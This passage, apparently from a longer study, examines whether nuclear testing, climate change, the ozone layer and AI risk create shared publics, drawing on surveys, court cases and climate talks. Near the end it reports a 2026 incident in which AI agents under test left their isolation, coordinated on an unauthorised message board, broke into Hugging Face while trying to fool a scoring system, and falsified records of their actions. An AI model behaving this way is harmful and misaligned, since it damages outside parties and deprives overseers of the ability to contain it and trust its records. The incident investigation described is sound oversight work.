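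### Why governments gave up testing more readily than weapons

Governments followed the 1963 treaty with a ban on all nuclear explosions, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996. The ban has 188 signatories but is not legally in force, because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, no country except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century. No ban on the weapons themselves has gained similar support and compliance, although the weapons are far more dangerous than the tests.

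Part of the reason is that fallout had already reached people. Tests put strontium into particular children, where laboratories could detect it. A warhead in a silo affects people abroad only through the risk of war, which its owners claim it reduces. Nobody can measure whether deterrence has prevented a war, or weigh that against the chance of an accidental one. In Dewey's terms, people could recognise the indirect consequences of testing, but they still disagree about what the consequences of possession are.

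The nuclear powers also had less to lose from stopping tests than from disarming. In 1963 they could move their tests underground, and by the 1990s the most experienced of them could maintain their weapons with computer models and laboratory work. A ban even helped them by making it harder for newcomers to catch up. The weapons themselves have no comparable substitute. The test bans resemble the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, where governments acted together once companies had a replacement to sell.

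Nuclear tests are also easier to detect than hidden warheads. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for nuclear explosions, while a few dozen warheads could be hidden in almost any guarded building. Very small tests are harder to detect. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting one in June 2020, but *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the seismic evidence as inconclusive. Inspectors could settle such cases by visiting the site, but only once the treaty is in force. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Washington and Moscow both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. If either does, the current restraint may not survive, because nobody can enforce it.

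Governments have limited possession of nuclear weapons as well. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly six times as many as now. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and most countries never built any. But the large cuts came from bargains between Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended, and the countries that renounced the bomb decided they were safer without it. Those that keep it are waiting for one another to make cuts. China has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), so China has little reason to accept a limit before they reduce theirs. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, President Donald Trump told Fox News that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, and that giving up 2,000, which he said China had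 asked for, would be hard for him.

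## Climate change: worldwide concern and its limits

Greenhouse gases resemble nuclear fallout more than warheads because they are already harming people who had little part in releasing them, and scientists can measure the gases and much of the harm. But fallout came from a handful of governments that could move their tests underground, whereas greenhouse gases come from almost everything people do with coal, oil, gas and cattle. Large majorities nearly everywhere say they want more done about climate change, so it is a good case for studying how much agreement about a danger helps people govern it.

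### Who emits and who suffers

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere within about a year, so a tonne emitted in Texas warms Pakistan as much as a tonne emitted in Karachi. The harm from warming depends on where people live and what they can afford. The 2022 floods in Pakistan affected about 33 million people and killed more than 1,700. Pakistan has about 3 per cent of the world's population and produces about 1 per cent of global emissions.

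In the *Climate Inequality Report 2023*, the economists Lucas Chancel, Philipp Bothe and Tancrède Voituriez roughly estimated that the richest tenth of the world's people cause 48 per cent of emissions and bear 3 per cent of the income losses from climate change, while the poorer half cause 12 per cent and bear 75 per cent. They measured losses relative to income, so the same damage counts for more when a poor family suffers it.

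In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) modelled the exposure of people in 68 countries to extreme weather over recent decades. Almost all these populations had experienced heatwaves and very heavy rain, while fewer had experienced droughts, wildfires or floods. In Bauer's terms, this is a similarity of fate. Heatwaves in Spain and India have a common cause, but the people who suffer them in one country have no dealings with those in the other.

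Climate change also differs from fallout in that most people exposed to it contribute to it. A Samoan family in 1966 did nothing to cause the fallout from the French bomb. A Pakistani farmer with a diesel pump contributes slightly to the warming that floods the farm, and a commuter in Houston contributes much more. Many of the people who would gain from controlling emissions would therefore also have to change how they live.

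### Living through extreme weather

People who have experienced events such as floods are only slightly more likely to see climate change as a problem. Across 302 estimates from 70 articles, the average correlation between experiencing such events and perceiving climate change as a problem is about 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in experience would then account for about 1 per cent of the differences in perception. For floods alone, the correlation is below 0.04. Correlations are higher when people report their own experiences than when researchers use weather records, perhaps because people who already worry about the climate are more likely to see a hot summer as part of climate change.

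Cologna and colleagues compared their estimates of each country's exposure to extreme weather with support for five climate policies among 71,922 people. For five of seven kinds of extreme weather, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive. Support was higher in countries with more wildfires and lower in those with more heavy rain, but both differences disappeared once the researchers allowed for land area and for how many people in each country believed in climate change. People who thought climate change had made their country's weather worse were more supportive. This fits Dewey's point that people have to trace consequences to a source before they can act on them. It does not show that tracing them creates support, since people who favour climate policy may be more inclined to blame climate change for a storm. The study also measured exposure by country, so it does not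 show whether respondents had been flooded themselves.

When extreme weather changes people's minds, the change tends not to last. In *Come Rain or Shine*, Sansone (2026) used a long-running survey of British households to compare people interviewed around the time of unusual heat. The heat raised concern about the climate by about 3 per cent of its average level, and the effect faded within two or three months. Repeated exposure over several years lowered concern, which suggests that people may get used to the heat. The University of New South Wales reports a similar pattern in Australian voting in *Study shows disaster can sway votes but won't deliver climate action* (2026). A disaster shortly before an election slightly raised support for Labor and the Greens. The gain was largest when the disaster came within a month of voting, and there was no sign of it after about four months.

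In July 2021, floods killed more than 180 people in Germany two months before a federal election. Garside and Zhai (2022), in *If not now, when?*, found that people in the affected areas were between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points more likely to vote Green than other Germans. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action* estimates that the local effect was close to zero, and only about two points even in the region with the most deaths and damage. These averages may hide opposite reactions. Methorst and Thum, in *Flooding the vote*, used individual voting histories and found that the flood made people who had not previously voted Green four to five points more likely to do so, but made previous Green voters less likely to stay with the party.

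The Greens gained support throughout Germany just after the floods. People who watched the disaster on television may therefore have reacted about as strongly as those who had to clean up after it, who had more urgent reasons to think about relief. This is what one would expect from Beck's account of staged risk, although the gain lasted only as long as the news coverage.

In the United States, party loyalty affects concern about climate change more than storms do. According to idw, a German science news service, researchers at the University of Gothenburg surveyed Americans before and after Hurricane Helene in 2024. They found no change in concern about the climate or support for climate policy, even among people the hurricane had hit. This is better evidence than most because they asked the same questions both times.

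Some European studies find larger effects. Bassetto, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous impacts of temperature extremes on climate attitudes and Green voting*, studied 25 countries between 2012 and 2022 and concluded that hotter warm spells had contributed to rising climate worry and rising support for green parties. *The centripetal pull of climate* (2025) finds that unusual heat before European Parliament elections over thirty years moved votes towards moderate parties. Heat may work differently from floods because it affects whole regions but leaves fewer people with damaged homes.

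Politicians seem to respond to extreme weather even less than voters do. CarbonCopy's *Study finds that extreme weather events do not draw political attention* (2024) describes an analysis of more than 260,000 press releases from 68 parties in nine European countries. After deadly weather, only Green parties said more about the environment, and only briefly.

People in most countries are worried about climate change, including many who have suffered no disaster. They must have learned about the danger mainly from sources such as scientists, schools and the news. This supports Dewey's view that the perception of shared consequences depends on inquiry and communication. It gives much less support to the hope that being harmed by climate change will lead people to organise.

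### What people expect of one another

The best evidence on whether people recognise that others share this concern comes from the Global Climate Change Survey, part of the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022. Interviewers spoke to nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, usually about a thousand in each, by telephone or face to face. They asked whether people would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, whether others in their country should try to fight it, and whether their government should do more.

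Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would give the 1 per cent, and another 6 per cent would give less. The share willing to give the full amount ranged from 30 to 93 per cent, and exceeded half in 114 of the 125 countries. Some 86 per cent thought people in their country should try to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. Willingness was higher in poorer countries, at 78 per cent in the poorest fifth and 62 per cent in the richest. It was also higher in hotter countries, even though individual disasters have weak effects on opinion. A country's usual climate may shape opinion in ways that a single disaster does not, and hot countries also differ from cold ones in many other respects.

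The interviewers then asked people to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would give the 1 per cent. The average guess was 43, which is 26 points too low. People guessed too low on average in all 125 countries.

When people underestimate how many others are willing to act, a willing majority can end up doing nothing. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 69 would pay into a climate fund if they expected at least half the town to join them. Each of them guesses that only 43 would, so nobody pays, although all 69 would have paid if they had known the true number. The empty fund then seems to confirm their guess. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for situations in which most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not.

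In the survey, for each additional person in 100 whom respondents expected to contribute, they were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing to contribute themselves. If beliefs about others caused this, closing the whole gap between expected and actual willingness would add about 12 points to the 69 per cent who were willing. But people's own willingness may instead shape their beliefs, because generous people tend to assume that others are generous. Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested the effect of correcting such beliefs in 11 countries and published the results in 2025. Participants underestimated the share of their compatriots who held pro-climate views by about 8 to 21 points, but telling them the true figure did little beyond making them slightly more willing to speak up.

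The gap is also large in the United States. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) reanalyses a survey by Gregg Sparkman and colleagues and finds that Americans underestimated support for climate positions by 17 to 42 percentage points, depending on the policy and on who was guessing. About 80 per cent supported building renewable energy on public land, but the average guess was 36 points lower. Homophily, the tendency to mix with people like oneself, would on its own presumably lead supporters to overestimate support, because most of their friends agree with them, but Democrats also guessed too low.

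People can also tell an interviewer they would give money without giving any. Their answers still bear some relation to what they do: in an American sample, people who said they would give 1 per cent of their income donated 43 per cent more to a climate charity than those who said they would not. But support falls when a policy would cost people money. Cologna and colleagues found that 82 per cent of people very much supported protecting forests and land, while only 29 per cent very much supported higher taxes on fossil fuels and 22 per cent taxes on foods such as beef. Another 41 per cent moderately supported the fuel taxes. A government could read these figures as majority support for taxing fuel, or as a warning that few people would defend the tax once it appeared on their bills.

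A public that crosses borders faces a more basic difficulty. Respondents to the Global Climate Change Survey were asked about others in their own country. The results show that Germans underestimate other Germans and Indians underestimate other Indians, but not what Germans and Indians expect of each other. Kymlicka would say that a worldwide community needs this recognition between people of different countries. People who have too little faith in their neighbours may well have less in strangers abroad.

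### The school strikes

A demonstration can correct such mistakes because everyone can see the crowd. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, began skipping school to sit outside the Swedish parliament. On 15 March 2019 more than a million people joined strikes in over 120 countries, and over one week that September organisers counted 7.6 million participants in 185 countries. Even half that number would make the September strikes among the largest protests ever held across borders.

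The strikes took place all over the world, but participants were not representative of the world's population. Mattias Wahlström and colleagues surveyed marchers in 13 European cities in March 2019 and found that about two-thirds of the school-age participants were girls and that many came from well-educated families. The movement's best-known activists were European. In January 2020 the Associated Press cropped the Ugandan activist Vanessa Nakate out of a photograph taken at Davos, leaving Thunberg and three other white Europeans. The agency apologised after Nakate protested.

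The strikers shared a slogan and a date, but they mostly made demands of their own governments. This sometimes worked. Marc Fabel and colleagues combined mobile-phone data with records of nearly 4,000 protests in Germany, and reported in 2025 that the Greens won more votes where the movement was stronger. They think this happened partly because children persuaded their parents, and partly because local newspapers and Green politicians paid more attention to the climate. People too young to vote had influenced an election, which most of the disasters in the studies did not do. But they did it through their families and within their own country, and a striker in Kampala could not reach German voters in that way.

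The pandemic stopped mass gatherings in the spring of 2020, and the movement never regained its size. In Germany, where it was strongest, organisers counted 1.4 million people in September 2019, about 250,000 in September 2023 and about 75,000 a year later. In late 2023 the German branch publicly distanced itself from the international movement's statements on the war in Gaza. Agreement about the climate had brought the branches together but did not give them a way to settle other disagreements.

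### Two assemblies chosen by lottery

The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to represent the world more evenly. It was the first attempt to gather a sample of humanity to deliberate on a political problem. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. Nicole Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, but she and her colleagues write frankly about what went wrong.

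A computer drew 100 points on the world map, with more populous areas more likely to be chosen. The points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States. A local organisation near each point then recruited four to six people. From this pool of 675, a second lottery chose one person per point so that the group matched the world's population by sex, age, education and opinion on whether climate change was a global crisis. Of those chosen, 32 per cent said it was not a global crisis and 8 per cent did not know.

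None of the lottery's points fell in the Pacific islands, the Bahamas or Haiti. With one seat for every 79 million people, the Pacific island countries together had about a one-in-seven chance of getting any seat. A lottery that gives everyone on earth the same chance will usually leave out small countries, even if rising seas threaten their existence. Giving such countries more seats would mean weighting people by their stakes, and Goodin and others found difficulties in doing that.

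The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, which was hard for some. One woman in South America rode twelve kilometres by motorbike to reach a translator, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Some hosts had recruited friends or acquaintances because knocking on strangers' doors was impossible during the pandemic or dangerous in their cities. Members often treated the facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates, so they learned more than they argued. Although the organisers had deliberately included doubters, nobody in the discussions that the evaluators examined denied climate change, and hardly anyone questioned economic growth. The evaluators think the choice of expert material may have narrowed the debate.

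The assembly produced a *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*, which called for sharing the burden fairly and for laws against the severe destruction of nature. The organisers had asked a very broad question and received broad answers. They presented an interim version at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, where the Secretary-General and other prominent people praised the project. No government had commissioned it or promised to respond, and Curato and colleagues found little evidence that it influenced policy. The members valued the experience, and some became activists.

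A successor met between January and March 2026 to discuss food and climate. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes how 105 members, again recruited through local organisations, deliberated in 14 three-hour online sessions. This time the lottery slightly favoured the Global South and places more exposed to climate change. At least 85 per cent of members supported each proposal in Global Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*. They wanted at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable methods, and governments to phase down industrial animal farming. Support for phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions, according to *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), a Democracy Without Borders article by Rich Wilson, one of the organisers.

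These proposals are more definite than the 2021 declaration, and they show that strangers from some 60 countries and territories can agree on more than generalities. Agreement was probably easier because none of them would have to face opposition from farmers afterwards. The assembly is also better connected than its predecessor. In November 2025, the Brazilian presidency of that year's UN climate conference launched a "Citizens' Track" to link local assemblies with a permanent global one, and promised ordinary citizens a role that PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) describes as direct and formal. However, governments still make the decisions and have not agreed to follow the citizens' advice.

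### From a Pacific classroom to the world court

The most successful campaign by people exposed to climate change began in 2019 with a group of law students at the University of the South Pacific. They wanted the International Court of Justice to give an opinion on what governments owe one another, and future generations, on climate change. Students cannot request an opinion from the court themselves, so they persuaded the government of Vanuatu to seek one through the UN General Assembly. More than 130 states came to support the idea, according to *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* by the law firm Hausfeld. The General Assembly made the request in 2023, with no votes against it.

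*Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), by IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows environmental negotiations, describes the climate case at the International Court of Justice in The Hague. In December 2024, 96 states and 11 international organisations spoke there, some of the states for the first time. In July 2025, the judges held unanimously that governments have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system, even if they have left the climate treaties, as the United States was doing with the Paris Agreement of 2015. A government may break international law by subsidising fossil fuels, granting licences to look for them, or failing to regulate companies. Those harmed by climate change may be entitled to reparations, as Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025) point out in *ICJ*.

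The International Court of Justice had left this kind of question open in the French fallout cases of the 1970s. In 2025 it had a clearer rule to apply, partly because of its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges cited that opinion for the principle that the duty to prevent harm covers worldwide damage as well as damage to a neighbouring state.

The campaign came closer than the strikes or the assemblies to giving people exposed to climate change authority over it, but it had to work through governments. The students needed Vanuatu to win a majority in the General Assembly. An advisory opinion is not binding, although national courts and negotiators can rely on it. The judges also did not say that individuals can hold a foreign government responsible. That depends on whether a particular treaty gives them the right, so a family in Apia would still generally need Samoa to make the claim.

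### The talks in Antalya

Governments had a chance to act on public opinion at COP31, the annual UN climate conference, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. It was the longest such conference ever and ended on 22 November, two days late, without the political agreement that the Turkish and Australian chairs had proposed. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected this "Antalya pact", which had no clear commitment to curb fossil fuels or increase climate finance.

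Chatterjee and Kung (2026) give a different account in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. They blame the European Union for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. They write that many developing countries were prepared to accept the pact even though they thought it offered too little money. In both accounts, the governments disagreed about who should give up what and who should pay for it, not about whether the danger was real. Vulnerable countries did not all take the same side.

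The conference works by consensus because governments have never adopted rules for voting on such matters. A few members can therefore block a decision that most would accept. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that delegates still agreed on 36 items, including arrangements for a fund that helps poorer countries adapt. *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (Paul, 2026) describes how smaller groups also went ahead on their own with initiatives on electricity, oceans and mountains, which gained support while the main talks were failing.

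The record looks better over a longer period. A draft of the failed pact, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), notes that some projections before the Paris Agreement put warming at more than 4 °C. If governments carry out their current plans in full, warming would be about 2.6 °C, which is still above the agreement's goal of well below 2 °C. By early November, 163 members had submitted new plans, but each government writes its own plan and faces no penalty for missing its targets.

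### The ozone layer

Governments dealt much more successfully with the CFCs that were destroying the ozone layer, and they did so without pressure from a mass movement across borders. After Rowland and Molina's warning in 1974, American shoppers began to avoid aerosol sprays, and the United States banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Diplomats had already agreed on a general treaty, and they added binding limits in Montreal in September 1987.

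The chemical industry resisted at first but later helped. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, backed international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join, and from 1990 it had a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. Unlike the climate conferences, the treaty also has a voting rule for when consensus fails. A two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member. Governments have never needed to use this rule. They have phased out about 99 per cent of the listed chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

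Judged by the five conditions, this should have been difficult. Everyone was exposed, but few people could have explained the chemistry. Most knew nothing about the negotiations, and they formed no organisation of their own. Scientists perceived the consequences, and diplomats acted for people who had not asked them to. This is compatible with Dewey's theory, which allows officials to look after those who bear the consequences, but it is hard to describe as self-government by a global public.

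The ozone case therefore shows that controlling a global danger does not always require a global public, but the same method might not work for climate change. CFCs were useful in refrigerators, sprays and foams, whereas fossil fuels provide about four-fifths of the world's energy, and some countries' economies depend on selling them. Experts and governments can usually arrange a cheap remedy without much help from the public, but an expensive one means imposing losses on people who will resist. Governments find that easier if voters support them and trust other countries to do their part. Even then, support within each of the main emitting countries might be enough, without a single public that spans them all.

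Solving a global problem doesn't settle whether the people affected should have a say in how it is solved. Nobody asked Samoans how fast the world should phase out CFCs, but they had little reason to complain, because a quick phase-out suited them and cost them little. With climate change, people disagree about how much warming to risk, how fast to cut emissions and who should pay. Experts, companies and powerful states could agree on a way to limit warming and still decide these questions against the interests of the people with the most to lose.

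Cheaper technology is making some of the climate problem more like the ozone problem, because solar panels and electric cars give governments something to switch to, as DuPont's substitutes for CFCs did. At Antalya, around 80 countries signed up to a target of meeting 35 per cent of the world's final energy demand with electricity by 2035, although the conference as a whole could not agree on a sentence about fossil fuels. These technologies do less to cut emissions from cement, cattle and long flights, and they do not cover the cost of the damage from past emissions.

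## Whether AI risk is shared and seen as shared

"AI risk" covers several dangers with different causes and victims, whereas greenhouse gases all add to one danger. Some people also stand to gain from what others fear. Whether AI meets the first of the five conditions, exposure to the same consequences, therefore depends on which danger is meant.

### Four dangers and who bears them

| Danger | Who causes it | Who bears it | Do the effects cross borders? |
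|---|---|---|---|
| Lost work | Employers who replace people, and companies that sell them the systems | Workers in the affected jobs and places that live on their wages | Sometimes, through outsourcing and trade |
| Misuse | People who use AI for fraud, break-ins or weapons | Usually particular victims, but everyone if a weapon spreads | Often |
| Concentrated power | Companies and governments that control the strongest systems | People who depend on them or live under them | Yes for a global company, less so for a government that watches its own citizens |
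| Loss of human control | Developers whose systems act against instructions | Bystanders, and at worst everyone | Yes |

The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that a quarter of the world's workers had jobs that generative AI could at least partly do. The share was 34 per cent in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones. Suppose an insurer replaces its call centres in Chicago and Manila with software. The two groups of workers have a similar fate in Bauer's sense, but they had been competing for the same calls, and each group might have kept its jobs longer if the insurer had closed the other office first. Customers who get quicker answers may see no harm.

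Misuse usually has particular victims too. In 2024 fraudsters staged a video call with fake versions of company executives and took about $25 million from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. That crime crossed borders but did not endanger the wider public. A virus designed with the help of AI could endanger everyone, as COVID-19 did. Concentrated power divides people more sharply, because a country's citizens may welcome a lead in AI that frightens its neighbours.

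Only extreme forms of misuse and loss of control would put everyone in the same danger, including the developers. These dangers are therefore the most likely to make rivals cooperate, as Beck hoped, but people also have the least experience with them.

### More than a billion participants

Dewey's definition assumes that we can distinguish the participants in a transaction from the outsiders it affects. More than a billion people now use AI, which makes them participants. If a woman in Leeds asks a chatbot about a rash and its advice harms her, the consequence is direct because she took part in the exchange. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, concerns this kind of harm. The state accuses the company of hiding serious risks from the people it marketed the chatbot to, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation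 State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

Dewey could still bring such cases under public control, as he did dentistry, because so many people have similar exchanges. The woman in Leeds is also an outsider to most of what an AI company does, including its decisions about which systems to train and how to test them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes an attack that the company's AI agents carried out in July 2026 mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so nobody outside the company could have been a customer for it.

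The definition therefore works if one applies it to each dealing separately instead of sorting people into users and bystanders. But the resulting public is less united than the one downwind of a bomb test. Its members pay for the technology and help fund the research that worries them. Someone may want strict controls on testing and also resent a rule that makes a favourite chatbot slower or more expensive. Other people have little choice about taking part, such as employees whose managers require them to use AI. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software may never have used AI at all.

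The communication scholar Mike Ananny applies Dewey's idea to generative AI in *To Reckon with Generative AI, Make It a Public Problem*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He gives dirty air and childhood education as examples of public problems, which shape life in a society even for people they don't directly harm. Ananny argues that generative AI is also a public problem because people increasingly use it as a language for learning about the world and one another. When it confidently invents facts, it harms more than the person who asked the question, because everyone has more reason to distrust what they read.

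If this is right, AI also affects how well people perceive other dangers, since more of them now learn about climate change from chatbots. The essay doesn't measure how much this has weakened or improved their understanding. A chatbot could also explain a technical report on river pollution to townspeople who would otherwise never read it.

### Who is worried

The best starting point for cross-national opinion is a survey that Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, conducted for the Pew Research Center. It covers 28,333 adults in 24 countries, interviewed between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans who answered that June. They said whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Some of the results, in percentages, were:

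| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 |
| Median of 25 countries | 34 | 42 | 16 |

Pew repeated the survey in 37 countries in 2026, questioning more than 50,000 people between February and June (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality. It also reports that concern is growing in some places and is especially common in high-income countries. In the United States, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent by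 June 2026 (TechSpot, 2026).

Income explains part of the difference between countries. People in richer countries have heard more about AI, and more of them do office work that it can take over. People in poorer countries may see it mainly as a chance to catch up. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, a 30-country survey, links excitement about AI to people's economic outlook. Younger adults also tend to be keener on AI.

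But South Korea is rich and has the smallest share of mainly worried people in the 2025 survey, while Brazil is much poorer and has nearly as large a share as the United States. Low concern can also mean that people have no opinion. About a quarter of Indians chose none of the three answers, and only 14 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI.

The wording of the questions also affects the results. Poushter and colleagues made people weigh concern against excitement. Ipsos asked about each separately and found that 52 per cent were excited about products that use AI and 53 per cent were nervous about them, so some people must have been both. Brazilians were among the most worried about AI in daily life in 2025, but GZERO Media (2026) describes a survey in which they were among the most hopeful that it would improve society. Opinion may have shifted in a year, but people could also expect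 AI to help Brazil and still dislike having more of it around.

People can also expect enormous consequences from AI without fearing them. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that compiles an annual index of AI statistics, reports that more than 80 per cent of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Southeast Asians are also among the most optimistic people in the world about AI. They could form a public in Dewey's sense, though perhaps one that wants government to promote AI more than restrain it.

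### Fear of catastrophe and support for international rules

Fear of an AI catastrophe has to be measured separately from views about AI in daily life, and most of the evidence on it comes from English-speaking countries. In a YouGov poll in June 2025, around four in ten Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of a sample of 330 Americans with those of 100 prominent people in the field. The Americans often feared that AI would get out of control, while the prominent people put more emphasis on regulation. The comparison is loose because the researchers took the prominent people's views from magazine interviews.

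Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and reported in 2025 that participants worried more about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophe. Reading about catastrophic risk made them more afraid of it but no less concerned about the immediate harms. Fear of catastrophe is therefore common in those two countries, but it is unclear how far the findings apply to others, such as Nigeria or Vietnam.

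Support for international rules looks strong. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Seventy per cent thought that AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters wanted international laws. People agree much less about who should write the rules. In the 25-country survey, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 53 per cent trusted the European Union. Only 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China, the two countries whose companies make most of the strongest systems. In 2026, The News International reports, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and several other places trusted China more. People in Pakistan might see a treaty that reassured Germans as a way of keeping Pakistan behind.

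None of this shows that people recognise each other as sharing a risk. A translator in Rome who is losing commissions and a mother in Sydney who dislikes her son's chatbot can both answer "more concerned than excited" without learning that the other exists. Even if they met, they might not see their troubles as shared. Ananny (2024) makes a related distinction in *Making Generative Artificial Intelligence a Public Problem*, noting that AI quickly became something to worry or be excited about, while it remained unclear whether it was a public problem.

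Surveys would give better evidence of a shared identity if they asked people who else they think is in the same position, what they would give up for those people, and whether they would accept a joint decision that went against them. It would also help to ask what they think others believe, since people badly underestimate their compatriots' concern about the climate. High trust in one's own government points, if anything, towards separate national publics. In India, 89 per cent of adults trusted their country to regulate AI, so an Indian who fears job losses has an obvious reason to turn to the Indian government rather than to a movement with Italians.

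### Tracing an attack to its source

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit flaws in software. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the outside world. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents began communicating on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. From 11 July, about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company with a platform that developers around the world use to share AI models.

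An error in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks. They were looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring system, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that system worked.

KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. During those days, Hugging Face could see the harm but did not know who was responsible. It was better placed than most victims because it had engineers who watch for intruders. A small business or a village clinic might have noticed only that its computers were behaving oddly, which is what Dewey meant by consequences that people feel but do not perceive.

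Most of the evidence about what had happened was in OpenAI's own files, whereas nuclear fallout left strontium-90 in children's teeth, where scientists with no connection to the weapons programme could measure it. Investigators from the independent evaluator METR and the research group Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and read unredacted records that the company chose to share. They took no fee. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report mentions anything important that the company withheld. They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. On the day the report was published, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed.

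The agents had also worked on altering the records of what they did, a problem that does not arise when measuring strontium in bone. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. There was so much material that the researchers had to give much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

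Governments could make such harm easier to trace by requiring companies to report incidents, giving investigators a legal right of entry, and having a third party keep a copy of the records where agents cannot reach it. These measures suit break-ins better than lost work. The translator in Rome cannot tell whether commissions are falling because of AI, a recession or a cheaper rival. To help show the cause, statistical offices would need to ask employers which tasks they have handed to machines, and publish the results in a form that translators would recognise as about them.

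### California's lawsuit

American states responded to the break-in as territorial publics. In August, 15 of them demanded answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The Iowa Attorney General's Office says they warned of an imminent risk of substantial harm "to their states". Alabama then issued its own subpoena.

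California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The state claims that OpenAI is a "public nuisance". Under California law, a nuisance is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, even if they do not suffer equally. This is very close to Dewey's idea of a public, with the attorney general as its official.

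Bonta also had to decide what to treat as the source of the attack, since attributing it to the agents would leave no person to hold responsible. Wells (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". The lawsuit calls the attack foreseeable and attributes it to how OpenAI tested its systems, and Bonta said it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. A court has not yet ruled on the dispute.

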